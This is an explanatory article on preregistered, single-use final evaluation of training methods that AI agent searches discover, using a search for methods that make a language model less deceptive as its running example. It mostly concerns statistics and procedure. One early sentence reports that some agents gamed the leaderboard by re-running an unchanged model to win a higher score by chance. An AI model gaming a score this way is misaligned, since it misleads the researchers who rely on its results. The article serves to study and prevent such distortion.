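# Preregistered single-use final evaluation of methods discovered by AI agents

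## What a preregistered single-use final evaluation is

A preregistered single-use final evaluation is a way to measure how good a method is after a long search has produced it. Researchers first fix the method, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. They deposit a dated plan that states what they will measure and what result would count as success. Then someone scores the method once, on data that was not used in the search, and the researchers publish the result even if it disappoints them. Most of these practices are old. Clinical trials have long required registration, and machine learning researchers have long held back a test set. The practices matter more now that AI agents (programs built on a language model that can write code, run it and react to the output) can carry out the search and score some 150 methods in two days.

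### The best of many scores

In an agent search, AI agents repeatedly propose methods, test them and use the results to try again. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes such a search in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Five agents worked in parallel to make Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, lie less when users put it under pressure. Each agent proposed a training method, fine-tuned the model with it (trained the model further on new examples) for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator returned a score based on MASK, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for lying under pressure. The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that the method had closed. The agents posted their results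 on a shared leaderboard, borrowed ideas from one another and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The best score from such a search is, on average, higher than the same method would get on new questions. Each score depends on both the method's quality and luck, because any batch of questions happens to suit some methods better than others. Picking the highest of 150 scores favors methods that were lucky as well as good, and the luck does not carry over.

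Suppose all 150 methods were equally good, with a true pass rate of 50%, and each was tested on its own random set of 200 questions. The best of them would still score roughly 59% on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison of agents with human researchers, and some of their agents exploited it by re-running an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

The size of the error varies widely in practice. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, audited their own program, which searched for good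 prediction models and chose among them by their test scores. They found an excess of only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a standard formula predicted, because all the candidates were scored on the same test cases and much of the luck was common to all of them. We can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the error but much less confident about its size, which is a reason to measure it on fresh data instead of subtracting an assumed amount.

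### What each set of data may influence

The textbook setup in machine learning has a training set, a validation set on which researchers compare candidate models, and a test set. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes a researcher as free to go back and forth between training and validation as often as needed, but allowed to use the test set "once and only once". An agent search needs slightly different names, because the agents can learn from validation scores, or somebody can use them to choose between methods.

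The *development set* is data on which the agents may see their methods' scores. It may influence anything about a method, including the idea, the training examples, the settings and the decision to abandon it for something else. The *selection set* stays hidden from the agents and may influence only which of their finished methods goes forward. Nobody trains, tunes or selects on the *sealed set*, so it can affect only what people believe about the method afterwards.

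Whether a dataset serves for development, selection or testing depends on how people use its scores, even if the agents never see the data. In the deception search, MASK was the development set. The researchers held back a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, which the agents' instructions never mentioned. From the leading methods on the MASK leaderboard, they chose the one with the highest DeceptionBench score for further tests. DeceptionBench thus became a selection set, and the chosen method's score on it was likely to overstate its performance because it was the best of several. Chen and colleagues therefore call DeceptionBench a validation set for that choice and use Petri as their test. Petri is an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios meant to draw bad behaviour out of another. This bias did not affect the DeceptionBench score of the method that ranked first on MASK, because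 DeceptionBench played no part in that ranking.

The same thing can happen with only one method. A researcher scores a model on the test set, finds the result lower than expected, adjusts the training to reduce overfitting and scores it again. The new score is no longer an unbiased estimate, because the first score influenced the change. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning work through a protocol designed to prevent this mistake, then asked what they would do about a disappointing test score. Three described steps that would have reused the test data. Six people are too few to establish a rate, but the result suggests that the mistake is easy to make, even for trained researchers who have just had the rule explained to them.

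### Three separate commitments

An evaluation described as "held out" or "preregistered" may rest on a commitment to freeze the method, to register the analysis plan, or to limit the uses of the data. Each commitment can be made without the others.

Freezing the method stops anyone from improving it after seeing the final score, or from scoring one version and publishing another. The usual tool is a hash, a short string computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Freezing does not stop anyone from freezing many methods and reporting the best. In the deception search, each agent wrote a description of its method, without results, and the system locked that description before anyone saw a score. All of the methods went through this step, and the highest score among them was still biased upwards. A hash also doesn't record when it was made. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026),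 a set of four preregistered studies of a language model, notes that only the researchers' private repository records the time of the freeze. An outsider can check that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but has to trust the researchers about when they wrote it.

Registering the analysis plan prevents a different error, which is choosing the measure of success after seeing the results. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes the key features as specifying the design and analysis beforehand, posting the plan where others can find it before observing any outcome, and reporting every planned analysis. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how far a post will spread on social media. A model can be right nearly 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, mostly because few posts do, yet explain about 35% of the variation in the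 number of re-posts. Someone who chose between these measures after seeing the results could report either near-perfect or modest success from the same data. In the deception case, the corresponding choices would include whether a refusal to answer counts as honest and which parts of the benchmark go into the average.

An analysis plan does not by itself guarantee that the data are fresh. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) addresses the objection that researchers can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. She proposes that the registration state how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. The objection is serious for the behavioural experiments on language models that she discusses, because they usually have no test set to hold back. It is much weaker when there is a sealed test set. Researchers are then expected to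 register only the winning method, and they can search as widely as they like beforehand because the search does not use scores from the sealed set. The number of methods tried is still worth disclosing, since it helps readers judge how far the winner's development score was likely to fall on the sealed set.

The limit on uses guards against methods being gradually tuned to the sealed data through repeated scoring. A use is any scoring of a method from which someone learns a result, even if they tell nobody. A single use gives a score that is right on average but can still be some way off. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still wrong by about 6 points.

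Clean data also doesn't make an unfair comparison fair. When Zhang and Zhao corrected their protocol, their program's win rate against two rivals fell from 59.4% to 34.3% of datasets. Choosing by test scores accounted for only 4.8 points of that fall. Most of the rest came from computing time, because their program had been using roughly twice its allowance. A sealed set used once would not have removed that advantage, so the analysis plan has to specify how much computing time each competitor may use.

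The three commitments cannot show that the metric measures the right thing. Researchers can register a measure that poorly reflects real-world success, or a dataset unlike anything the method will be used on, and still carry out every later step correctly. For example, a model might learn to recognise the style of MASK questions, answer those honestly and lie elsewhere. It would then get an excellent score on a sealed set of further MASK questions, and the score would be accurate for questions of that kind. Chen and colleagues used several differently framed tests for this reason, but they still describe all the tests as proxies for misbehaviour in deployment.

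The pass mark also warrants suspicion. The search rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. But on deception and four other problems, the model's score for following instructions fell by 9.5 to 12 points and the methods still passed, because the check used too few questions to distinguish a drop of that size from noise.

### Preregistration and registered reports

A bad metric is best caught before anyone has used the data on it, and registered reports include a review at that stage, which preregistration does not require. *The Case Against Registered Reports* (Gundersen, 2021) explains that in preregistration, researchers deposit their plan in a public repository without needing anyone's approval. In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the experiment, and the journal provisionally promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome, as long as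 the researchers follow the method they described. This promise is meant to counter the "file drawer" problem, the habit of leaving unwelcome results unpublished. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* adds that people who doubt a claim can help agree on a fair test of it in advance, which leaves them less room to dismiss the result later.

Registered reports delay the work and require finding qualified reviewers before it begins. Gundersen checked the websites of the twenty top-ranked AI journals and found none that accepted registered reports at the time. He concluded that they would clearly be valuable in the field, though only for research that tests a hypothesis. The terms are also used inconsistently. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used "pre-registration" in 2020 and 2021 for what most other fields would call a registered report.

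Neither form makes a plan good or ensures that people keep to it. Researchers often deviate even from detailed plans, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that following a plan strictly can also do harm by locking them into a faulty analysis. The workable rule seems to be that researchers may depart from a plan if they say so and give the reason. In one mild case, *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of what neural networks learn about fluids, amended its first plan seven minutes after committing it and reported both the change and its timing. Two brief trial runs had finished by then, but no evaluation had been run.

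### The sequence from search to publication

Suppose a laboratory wants to run the deception search with a sealed set. Before the agents start, a custodian obtains fresh test cases and shows them to nobody. The custodian is the person or body that will hold the sealed set and run the final scoring.

Opinions differ on what the laboratory should register and when. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose registering nearly everything before the search: the model, the tools, the budget, the baseline, the statistics and the rule for picking a winner. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of machine learning models*, propose waiting until the search is over, because a search settles thousands of details that nobody could specify in advance. The researchers then deposit the finished model, with all its weights and every step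 of data preparation. Hofman and colleagues propose two registrations, one of the question and the metric before training and one of the finished model before testing.

The split is well suited to an agent search. Late registration is enough to keep the final number unbiased, but it lets the search results influence what the team chooses to test. A team that has seen its agents reduce one kind of lie but not another may be tempted to register a test of only the first kind.

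The agents now search, reading their scores on the development set. When they finish, the laboratory scores perhaps five of the leading methods on the selection set and takes the best. It freezes that method by recording hashes of the code, the trained weights and the settings. Then it registers the rest of the plan, including how many cases the custodian will score, how to treat refusals, which baseline to run alongside and what counts as success. Ning and colleagues write the success criterion as

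LCB[μ(A*) − μ(b)] ≥ δ_min

Here μ is the average score over the cases of interest, A* is the frozen method, and b is the baseline. LCB is the lower confidence bound, the lowest value that is plausible given the data, and δ_min is the smallest gain that would matter. If δ_min is 5 points and the method beats the baseline by 12 points with a lower bound of 4, the method fails because the lower bound is below δ_min.

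The custodian checks that the method matches its hashes, runs it and the baseline through the same script, and releases the result. Software can enforce part of this. In two of the three studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, the code would not open the sealed data unless the plan was committed and unmodified.

The laboratory then publishes the score with the plan and any deviations, whether or not the method passed. Evaluations that stop early should be reported too, since otherwise a team could abandon the ones that were going badly without reporting them. Ning and colleagues handle this by setting a limit in advance on the total risk of a false success and counting every evaluation that starts toward that limit, even if it never finishes.

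If the method fails, the agents can go back to work, but they will need a new sealed set for the next attempt. *HydroJEV* (2026), a paper on a tool for telling cyber-attacks from faults in water networks, ran four such rounds and reused each round's sealed sets as development data for later rounds. It also had seven language models answer the second round's sets after the tool's results were known. Strictly, those were further uses of the sets, but the models received the same question as the tool, which left little room to adapt the question to the earlier scores.

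## How a method and its analysis plan are frozen

Freezing only the code, trained weights and settings is usually not enough for a method found by agents. A good test is whether a stranger could run the frozen files and get the same scores, within ordinary noise. Agents make hundreds of small choices during a search, and nobody can ask them about those choices after their session ends, so anything missing from the files is probably lost.

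### What goes into the freeze

The laboratory first has to decide whether it is testing a model or a recipe, which consists of the training code, the training examples, the settings and the random seeds (numbers that determine the computer's random choices, such as the order of the examples). If it freezes only the trained weights, the sealed score describes one model. A recipe's score describes what another team could expect from using the method. Training runs in the deception search were short, so a laboratory could train five models from one recipe, with seeds it chose beforehand, and freeze the recipe together with all five models. When a model takes months to train, freezing only the weights is practical, and the laboratory should limit its claims to that model.

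If an agent used another language model to help write its training examples, running the same generation script a month later could produce different ones. It is therefore safer to freeze the examples themselves. The script is worth keeping too, because outsiders can use it to check whether the agent was imitating the test.

The frozen plan must include prompts word for word. Vaccaro illustrates why with a simulation of anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull a later estimate towards it. She ran every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the truth, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the same experiment. Some versions showed no anchoring, some showed the reverse, and some showed more than people usually do. A researcher free to choose the version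 afterwards could have reported any of these results.

The judge, the language model that labels each answer as honest or not, should be frozen along with the method. The freeze should include its exact version and its prompt. A judge with downloadable weights is preferable because the laboratory can hash the weights. Companies that offer models over the internet may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) ran a preregistered test of AI agents that manage a simulated greenhouse for a year. They confirmed that the planned model and provider had answered all 21,134 calls, but could not rule out that a provider had altered a model between the two parts of the study. A partial safeguard is to have the judge regrade a fixed batch of old answers on the day of the evaluation and check whether its labels have changed.

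Even the analysis software can affect the results. When Ding and Feng repeated one analysis on a different computer platform, one end of a confidence interval moved by 0.46 euros per square metre, almost a quarter of the smallest difference they had declared meaningful. None of their test outcomes changed, but a shift of that size could easily change whether a method meets a success criterion based on a lower bound. The usual remedy is a container image, a single file that holds the operating system and every software package in fixed versions.

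The last things to freeze are the rule that picked the method and the complete log of the search. The rule might be "of the five methods with the highest development scores, take the one with the highest selection score, and settle ties in favour of the earlier one". Anyone can then apply the rule to the log and check whether it yields the frozen method. If a researcher had picked the method by hand, its sealed score would still be unbiased, but it would be a much weaker guide to what the next agent search would deliver, because it would partly reflect the researcher's judgement.

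### Hashes, salted commitments and dated deposits

SHA-256, a common hash function, computes a string of 64 characters from any file, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The laboratory hashes every file in the freeze, writes the hashes in a list and then hashes the list. The final hash represents the whole freeze and is short enough to print in a paper. If the custodian gets a different final hash on the day of the evaluation, comparing the two lists shows which file changed.

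Plain hashes don't protect secrets that are easy to guess. Suppose the laboratory wants to prove that it fixed a random seed in advance without revealing the seed to the agents. If it publishes the hash of a six-digit seed, anyone can find the seed almost instantly by hashing all million candidates. The laboratory therefore publishes a salted commitment, which is the hash of the seed joined to a long random string called a salt. When it later reveals the seed and the salt, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed the seed.

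Ding and Feng committed in this way to the seed that generated their 48 test sites. They have kept the seed secret so that other people's agents can be tested on the same sites without having seen them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the commitment yet.

A hash also needs a date from someone other than its author. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell et al.) describes the usual solution, uploading the plan to a time-stamped public repository such as the Open Science Framework, where it can stay hidden until the researchers release it. The date on a Git commit is weaker evidence because the author can set it to anything. Pushing the commit to a public host before the evaluation helps if the host keeps its own record of when the commit arrived.

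Ding and Feng used software to enforce their freeze. It would not start the main run unless 167 files matched their locked hashes. It also required the six prompts, method versions, model and provider identities, seed commitments and computing environment to match. They locked the main analysis code later, while the experiments were running but before any scores existed.

Ding and Feng's first lock left out the registration documents, so the program would still have started if somebody had rewritten the plan. Adding the plan to the list of locked files would have taken a minute. There is no particular reason to suspect a change, because they pushed the plan to their repository before the run and recorded its hashes afterwards, but the evidence for this is the repository's history, not the lock.

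### Templates for the plan

Writing the plan is harder than locking it, because researchers have to foresee choices they have not yet faced. The template in Vaccaro lists those choices for experiments on language models. Researchers enter the exact version of each model ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not "GPT-4"), the sampling settings, the limits on length, time and retries, and every prompt. For each confirmatory hypothesis, they name the outcome, the statistical test and the threshold. They say whether they will exclude refusals, retry them or count them as a separate category of answer. To show that a result holds across several prompts or models, they list every one in advance and report the result for each.

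Researchers also have to state on the form how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. An agent search can meet this requirement unusually well because the frozen log lists every method in order with its score. The researchers must themselves report anything they did before the log began, such as an earlier search they abandoned.

A plan can include rules for revising it. One of Vaccaro's examples adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder questions if it is above 90%. Researchers also sign a statement that they have not started collecting data. She accepts that researchers can lie about this. A sealed set makes lying harder, because the custodian can say whether anyone has opened it.

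Carro and colleagues propose a broader protocol, modelled on one that data-mining teams have used since the 1990s. Its six phases are goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register at the end of the planning phase and finish with a report that explains every deviation. They also write down why they are evaluating before they decide what to measure, which is useful because the purpose affects how strict the checks need to be. For example, a laboratory needs a strict check for side effects if it wants to know whether to train its next model with the deception method, but it can use a looser one if it only wants to know whether its agents found something real.

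Two steps in the protocol are too permissive for a sealed set. First, evaluators run pilot tests after registration and may adjust the protocol if the pilots reveal problems. This is harmless on the selection set, but running a pilot on sealed items would already count as using them. Later, evaluators explore the data for unexpected patterns and may adjust the analysis plan before carrying out the planned analysis. In a single-use evaluation, the planned analysis has to come first, and anything the exploration suggests has to go in a separate part of the paper.

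We also don't know yet how well evaluators follow the protocol in practice. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, but five are existing studies they fitted it to after the fact, and the sixth is hypothetical.

### Scoring the method without touching it

A frozen method can still fail in the final evaluation because the sealed data come in a slightly different format. Someone then has to edit the frozen code after the sealed data have been opened. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, guard against this in Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 research tasks that AI agents built from published papers. Each task has a visible test for development and a hidden test for the final score. The agents that design the tests must make the hidden test work through the same interface as the visible one, with no retraining or code changes, so a method that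 runs on the visible test should also run on the hidden one.

The scoring script is allowed to read only a method's outputs. In one task, a checking agent found that the script loaded a model built with the original paper's technique, so it could not have scored a method that worked differently. The agent rewrote the script to read a file of predictions from any method.

Before the hidden test starts, the system makes the folder containing the method read-only. If the test crashes, the agent gets five turns to fix problems outside the method, such as a missing software package. If that fails, it gets up to three more turns in which it may change the method itself. The system gives the agent a stricter instruction to be honest during these turns and flags them in the record. The hidden data and the scoring script stay locked throughout.

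The exception makes sense for a benchmark that needs many trials to finish with a score. In a single-use evaluation it would defeat the purpose, because the custodian would score a method that someone had changed after registration. A rehearsal removes most of the need for the exception. The custodian runs the frozen method on a few dummy items in the sealed format, and if something breaks, the laboratory repairs the method and freezes it again without using up the single evaluation. The deception method's interface is simple anyway, since the script sends each model a text and saves the reply.

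### A plan for a method that reduces deception

Suppose the laboratory has a winning recipe and five models trained with it, and the custodian holds 1,000 sealed items. Each item gives the model a reason to lie, and a separate neutral question establishes what the model takes to be true. A plan could look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Part of the plan | What the laboratory commits to |
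|---|---|
| Claim | The recipe makes Gemma-2-2B honest under pressure more often than simple honesty training does |
| Primary outcome | Share of the 1,000 items with an honest answer, averaged over five models; refusals and evasions count as not honest |
| Baseline | Gemma-2-2B trained for the same time on plain examples of honest answers, also five models |
| Smallest useful gain | 5 percentage points |
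| Seeds | 1 to 5 for the method and for the baseline, with no replacements |
| Statistical test | Comparison item by item; success if the lower bound on the gain is at least 5 points |
| Capability check | 2,000 instruction-following questions; the lower bound on the change from the original model must be above −3 points |
| Crashes | A broken or empty answer counts as not honest; the custodian may retry a failed connection twice |
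| Missing answers | After two retries, a missing answer counts as not honest for the method and as honest for the baseline |
| Publication | All results, item by item, whether or not the method passes |

Counting refusals as failures stops a method from winning by teaching the model to refuse everything. It is also a little unfair when a refusal is justified, so the laboratory should report the share of outright lies as a secondary outcome.

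The baseline should be something a sensible team would do without any agents. Almost any honesty training might beat the original model, so beating that model would be weak evidence that the search was useful. In their pilot, Ding and Feng found that their planned baseline, a numerical optimiser, did worse after a full year of simulated experiments than a standard greenhouse setting with no experiments. They replaced it before they ran anything on the test sites. A laboratory can do the same check on its development set, as long as it settles on the baseline before the freeze.

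For the statistical test, the analysis script averages each item over the five models on each side and takes the difference between method and baseline. Call the mean of these 1,000 differences D. The lower bound is then D − 2·SE, where SE is the standard error, a measure of how far D is likely to be off by chance:

SE² = s_d²/1000 + s_A²/5 + s_B²/5

Here s_d is the spread of the differences between items, s_A is the spread of overall scores among the method's five models, and s_B is the same for the baseline. The last two terms account for variation between seeds, because the claim is about the recipe and a different seed would have given a slightly different model. The factor of 2 is somewhat stricter than the usual 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound because five models give only a rough estimate of the spread.

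If s_d is 50 points and both s_A and s_B are 2 points, SE is about 2 points. The method must then beat the baseline by about 9 points on the sealed items for the lower bound to reach 5, and it needs a true advantage of nearly 11 points to have an 80% chance of passing. The laboratory can estimate the spreads on its selection set and calculate these thresholds beforehand. If it expects a gain of 7 points, it should ask for more items or train more models before it uses the sealed set. Adding items helps only up to a point, because it shrinks the first term in the SE formula but not the other two.

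The formula assumes that the items are independent. If the custodian produced 1,000 items by varying 100 scenarios, the items are not independent, so the script should average within each scenario and treat the 100 scenarios as the units. Ding and Feng did the same with repeated runs, averaging the runs on each site and treating the 48 sites as the units.

Unlike the check in the original search, this capability check passes a method only if there is evidence that any damage is small. With 2,000 questions and the same spread of 50 points, the lower bound lies about 2 points below the observed change (ignoring differences between seeds), so a harmless method will usually pass. With 200 questions it would lie 7 points below, and even a harmless method would usually fail, so using too few questions now lowers a laboratory's chance of passing.

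The plan needs a rule for crashes because researchers may be tempted to repeat a run that went badly and call it a technical fault. Ding and Feng counted badly formatted replies and exhausted budgets as part of a method's performance. They repeated runs only when a connection dropped, and they kept the records of the failed attempts. Lu and colleagues likewise retry trials when the infrastructure fails, but never because an agent did poorly. The model plan's rule for missing answers is deliberately harsh so that nobody can benefit from losing data. If ten answers per model are missing on each side, the rule lowers the measured gain by at most 2 points.

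### When the plan changes after results exist

Researchers can still amend a frozen plan after seeing results. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tested whether an AI agent could choose its own research question and carry the study through to a finished paper. After a successful pilot run, Fujimura froze the system with a SHA-256 hash of every file and registered five further runs, excluding the pilot. The plan required every run to count once it had started. When three of the five had finished and their results were known, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as the first of the five, arguing that its instructions, models and settings were identical to the later runs'. The fifth registered run never took place. Fujimura reports all this openly as a deviation and says that all five runs, counting the pilot, produced a complete paper.

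The paper reports the results of each run separately, so readers can undo the part of the amendment that counted the pilot. Two AI reviewers gave the five papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. Without the pilot, the averages are 5.5 and 4.25, so counting it lowered both slightly. Fujimura also decided to treat the reviews of the PDF versions as the main result after seeing one reviewer's scores for the plain-text versions. That reviewer's average was 5.4 for both versions, so the choice did not change it.

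The pilot is weak evidence about the completion rate, because Fujimura froze the system only after the pilot had worked. If it had failed, the natural response would have been to improve the system and run a new pilot, and the failure would never have been counted, so the pilot was almost certain to be recorded as a success. Without it, the registered record is four completed runs out of four, and the outcome of a fifth is unknown. Four out of four is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 47%. A fifth success would have raised that lower bound only to 55%, while a failure would have changed the headline result to four out of five.

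Disclosure was enough for the choices that readers could reverse with the published data, but not for the run that never happened. The same distinction applies to the deception plan. If the laboratory promotes a secondary outcome to the main result, which clinical trial researchers call outcome switching, readers with the item-by-item results can switch it back. If the laboratory looks at the first 800 items, likes the result and stops, disclosing this does not give readers the results for the other 200.

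Following the frozen plan is sometimes worse than departing from it. Partway through their study, Ding and Feng found that their code had been giving the baseline its inputs in alphabetical order instead of the order used in its training. The locks had preserved this mistake, and the tests beforehand had missed it because they used a different path through the code. Correcting the order raised the baseline's average from 31.10 to 33.62 euros per square metre. Its lead over one of the language models, GLM-5.3 Flash, grew from 1.43, which could have been chance, to 3.99, which almost certainly was not.

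Strictly speaking, the corrected run was a second use of the test sites, but it is still fairly convincing. The error had one obvious correction, the sites and seeds stayed the same, the locked analysis code ran once on the new data, and the paper reports the old results next to the new ones. However, people look harder for bugs when they dislike a result, and neither hashes nor disclosure can show how hard someone looked.

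If the scoring script for a sealed evaluation has a bug, the custodian can rescore the saved answers without running the method on the items again, and publish both results. If the bug is in the method, the registered result should stand, and a repaired version counts as a new method.

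## Theory: how often a sealed test set can be used

A laboratory whose method has failed its final evaluation will want to repair the method and try again on the same 1,000 items, since new ones take time and money to make. Statistical theory quantifies how this reuse affects the reliability of the next score. The effect depends at least as much on what the custodian tells the laboratory after each attempt as on the number of attempts.

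### From one method to many

Take a single frozen method and n items drawn independently from the population of questions we care about, each with a score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the average score on those items lands more than ε away from the method's true average:

P(|score − true average| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

If the custodian scores M methods, the chance that at least one of the scores is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2M·exp(−2nε²). Adding up chances in this way is called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to d, the chance of error that the laboratory will accept, and solving for ε gives

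ε = sqrt(ln(2M/d) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − d, all M scores are within ε of their true values. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula to study AI agents that do machine learning research.

For n = 1,000 and d = 0.05, testing one method (M = 1) gives ln(40) = 3.69. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. For 100 methods fixed in advance, ln(4,000) = 8.29 and the margin is 6.4 points. Testing a hundred times as many methods widens the margin by only about half because the margin depends on the logarithm of M.

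The formula gives a wider margin than necessary even for one method. The usual normal approximation would give 3.1 points for a method that scores around 50%. The formula's margins double for an item-by-item difference between a method and a baseline, because the difference can run from −1 to 1. The model plan for the deception method avoids most of this extra width by estimating the spread from the data instead of assuming the largest possible spread.

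### Counting the methods an agent could have submitted

The formula holds only if nobody used information about the sealed items to choose the M methods. An agent that sees its first score on those items before designing its second method breaks this condition, so setting M = 2 would be wrong.

We can get around this by counting every method that the agent could have submitted. Suppose we fix the agent's code, random seeds, development data and everything else except the custodian's answers. Its first method is then fixed, and if the custodian answers only pass or fail, there are two possible second methods, four possible third methods, and so on. Over 20 uses this makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 methods. All of them are fixed before the custodian scores anything, so the union bound covers them, including the 20 that the agent submits. The margin is sqrt(17.55/2,000), or 9.4 points.

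Reporting exact scores widens the margin far more. A method can get anywhere from 0 to 1,000 items right, so the tree of possible methods branches 1,001 ways at every use, one for each possible score. After 20 uses, the tree holds about 10⁵⁷ methods and the margin is 26 points.

| How the custodian uses the 1,000 items | Possible methods (M) | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One method | 1 | 4.3 |
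| Up to 20 attempts, pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 5.8 |
| 100 methods fixed in advance | 100 | 6.4 |
| 20 adaptive uses, pass or fail | about 1 million | 9.4 |
| 3 adaptive uses, exact scores | about 1 million | 9.4 |
| 20 adaptive uses, exact scores | about 10⁵⁷ | 26 |

Three exact scores therefore weaken the guarantee as much as 20 pass-or-fail verdicts. Stopping at the first pass weakens it much less, because another attempt happens only if every earlier one failed, so the tree has a single branch. If the custodian instead returns the result on every item after one failure, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible next methods. The margin for the next method is then 59 points, which is too wide for a useful guarantee.

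Adding test items reduces the error margin, but slowly. Keeping the margin at its single-use value of 4.3 points over 20 uses would require about 4,800 items if each use reports only pass or fail, and about 57,000 if each use reports an exact score.

All of these bounds are worst-case, so they hold for any agent, including one trying to extract the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes such an attack on a test with two possible labels per item. The attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps the lists that get at least half the items right, and then submits their majority vote. This requires no knowledge of the subject, yet the vote's score rises above 50% by an amount that grows with sqrt(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items. With 20 submissions and 1,000 items, the rise is only about 3 points by a rough calculation, far below the bound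 of 26, though a cleverer attack could do more.

A recipe for making a model more honest is poorly suited to such an attack, because it can't easily target particular items that nobody outside has read. The error in practice should therefore be much smaller than the bound, and the experiments with agents discussed later mostly find that it is. The bound is useful when the laboratory needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the agents behaved.

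### The reusable holdout

Pass-or-fail answers tell a researcher very little about what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to give numerical answers to a large number of adaptive questions. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, relies on the custodian already having some other estimate of each method's score. In an agent search this could be the score on the development set. The custodian chooses a threshold T, say 4 points, and a budget B, and then does the following for each method:

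1. Score the method on the sealed set and find the difference from its development score.
2. If the difference is below T, give or take some random noise, return the development score unchanged.
3. If the difference is larger, return the sealed score with fresh noise added, and reduce B by one.
4. When B reaches zero, stop answering.

The agent learns almost nothing about the sealed items as long as its development scores are about right. When a score is wrong, the noise limits how much the correction reveals about the items. The noise provides differential privacy, which means that swapping any single item for another would hardly change the probability of any answer. The agent can therefore barely detect whether any one item is present, so it cannot fit its methods to the items.

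The theorem guarantees that, with probability 1 − β, every answer about m adaptively chosen methods is within τ of the truth until the agent has submitted B methods whose development scores were off by more than τ/2. The required number of sealed items, n, grows with the logarithm of m, so the custodian can in principle answer a number of questions exponential in n. The theorem assumes that the items are independent, that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent sees the sealed set only through these answers. The development scores can come from any source.

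The constants make this impractical for a test set of ordinary size. For 20 methods, a tolerance of 10 points, β = 0.05 and the smallest possible budget, B = 1, the theorem's condition requires about 1.1 million items. Plain pass-or-fail answers give a slightly tighter margin with only 1,000 items. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose much looser ones for their own experiment.

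In that experiment, a simulated analyst had 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy, matching the experiment's chosen threshold. In a second version, 20 of the attributes were somewhat predictive of the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

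This is good evidence that the mechanism can work with far fewer items than the proof requires, but only for one simple analyst. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) later gave explicit confidence bounds for Thresholdout, but they are still wide. The margin is at least T/√β, where T is the threshold and β is the allowed probability of error. For a threshold of 4 points and 95% confidence (β = 0.05), that is about 18 points.

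The budget lasts only if most of the development scores are accurate. This is a practical difficulty in agent searches, because a laboratory most wants to check the methods at the top of the leaderboard, where the scores are most inflated. A score from the selection set would be a better estimate to start from.

### The Ladder

Running a competition leaderboard is easier than running a general question-answering system, because only the best score so far has to be accurate. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to exploit this. It stores the lowest error rate reported so far. For each new entry, it computes the error rate on the hidden items. If this is lower than the stored rate by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder reports the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the stored rate, so the participant learns only that the entry was not clearly better.

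The proof counts possible histories, as above. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by steps of η only about 1/η times, so nearly all the answers are repeats, and the whole exchange can be described by a short list of when the record changed and its new values. With a suitable η, after k adaptive entries the announced record differs from the true error rate of the best entry by at most roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. This bound depends on k only through its logarithm, whereas with exact scores the attack described earlier causes an error that grows with the square root of k.

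The Ladder gives a better bound than exact scores at large scale, but not at small scale. For 20 entries and 1,000 items, its explicit bound is over 30 points even with the best choice of η, which is worse than the bound for exact scores. For 1,000 entries and 100,000 items, it is under 9 points, compared with 24 for exact scores. The Ladder therefore suits a public leaderboard much better than a final evaluation.

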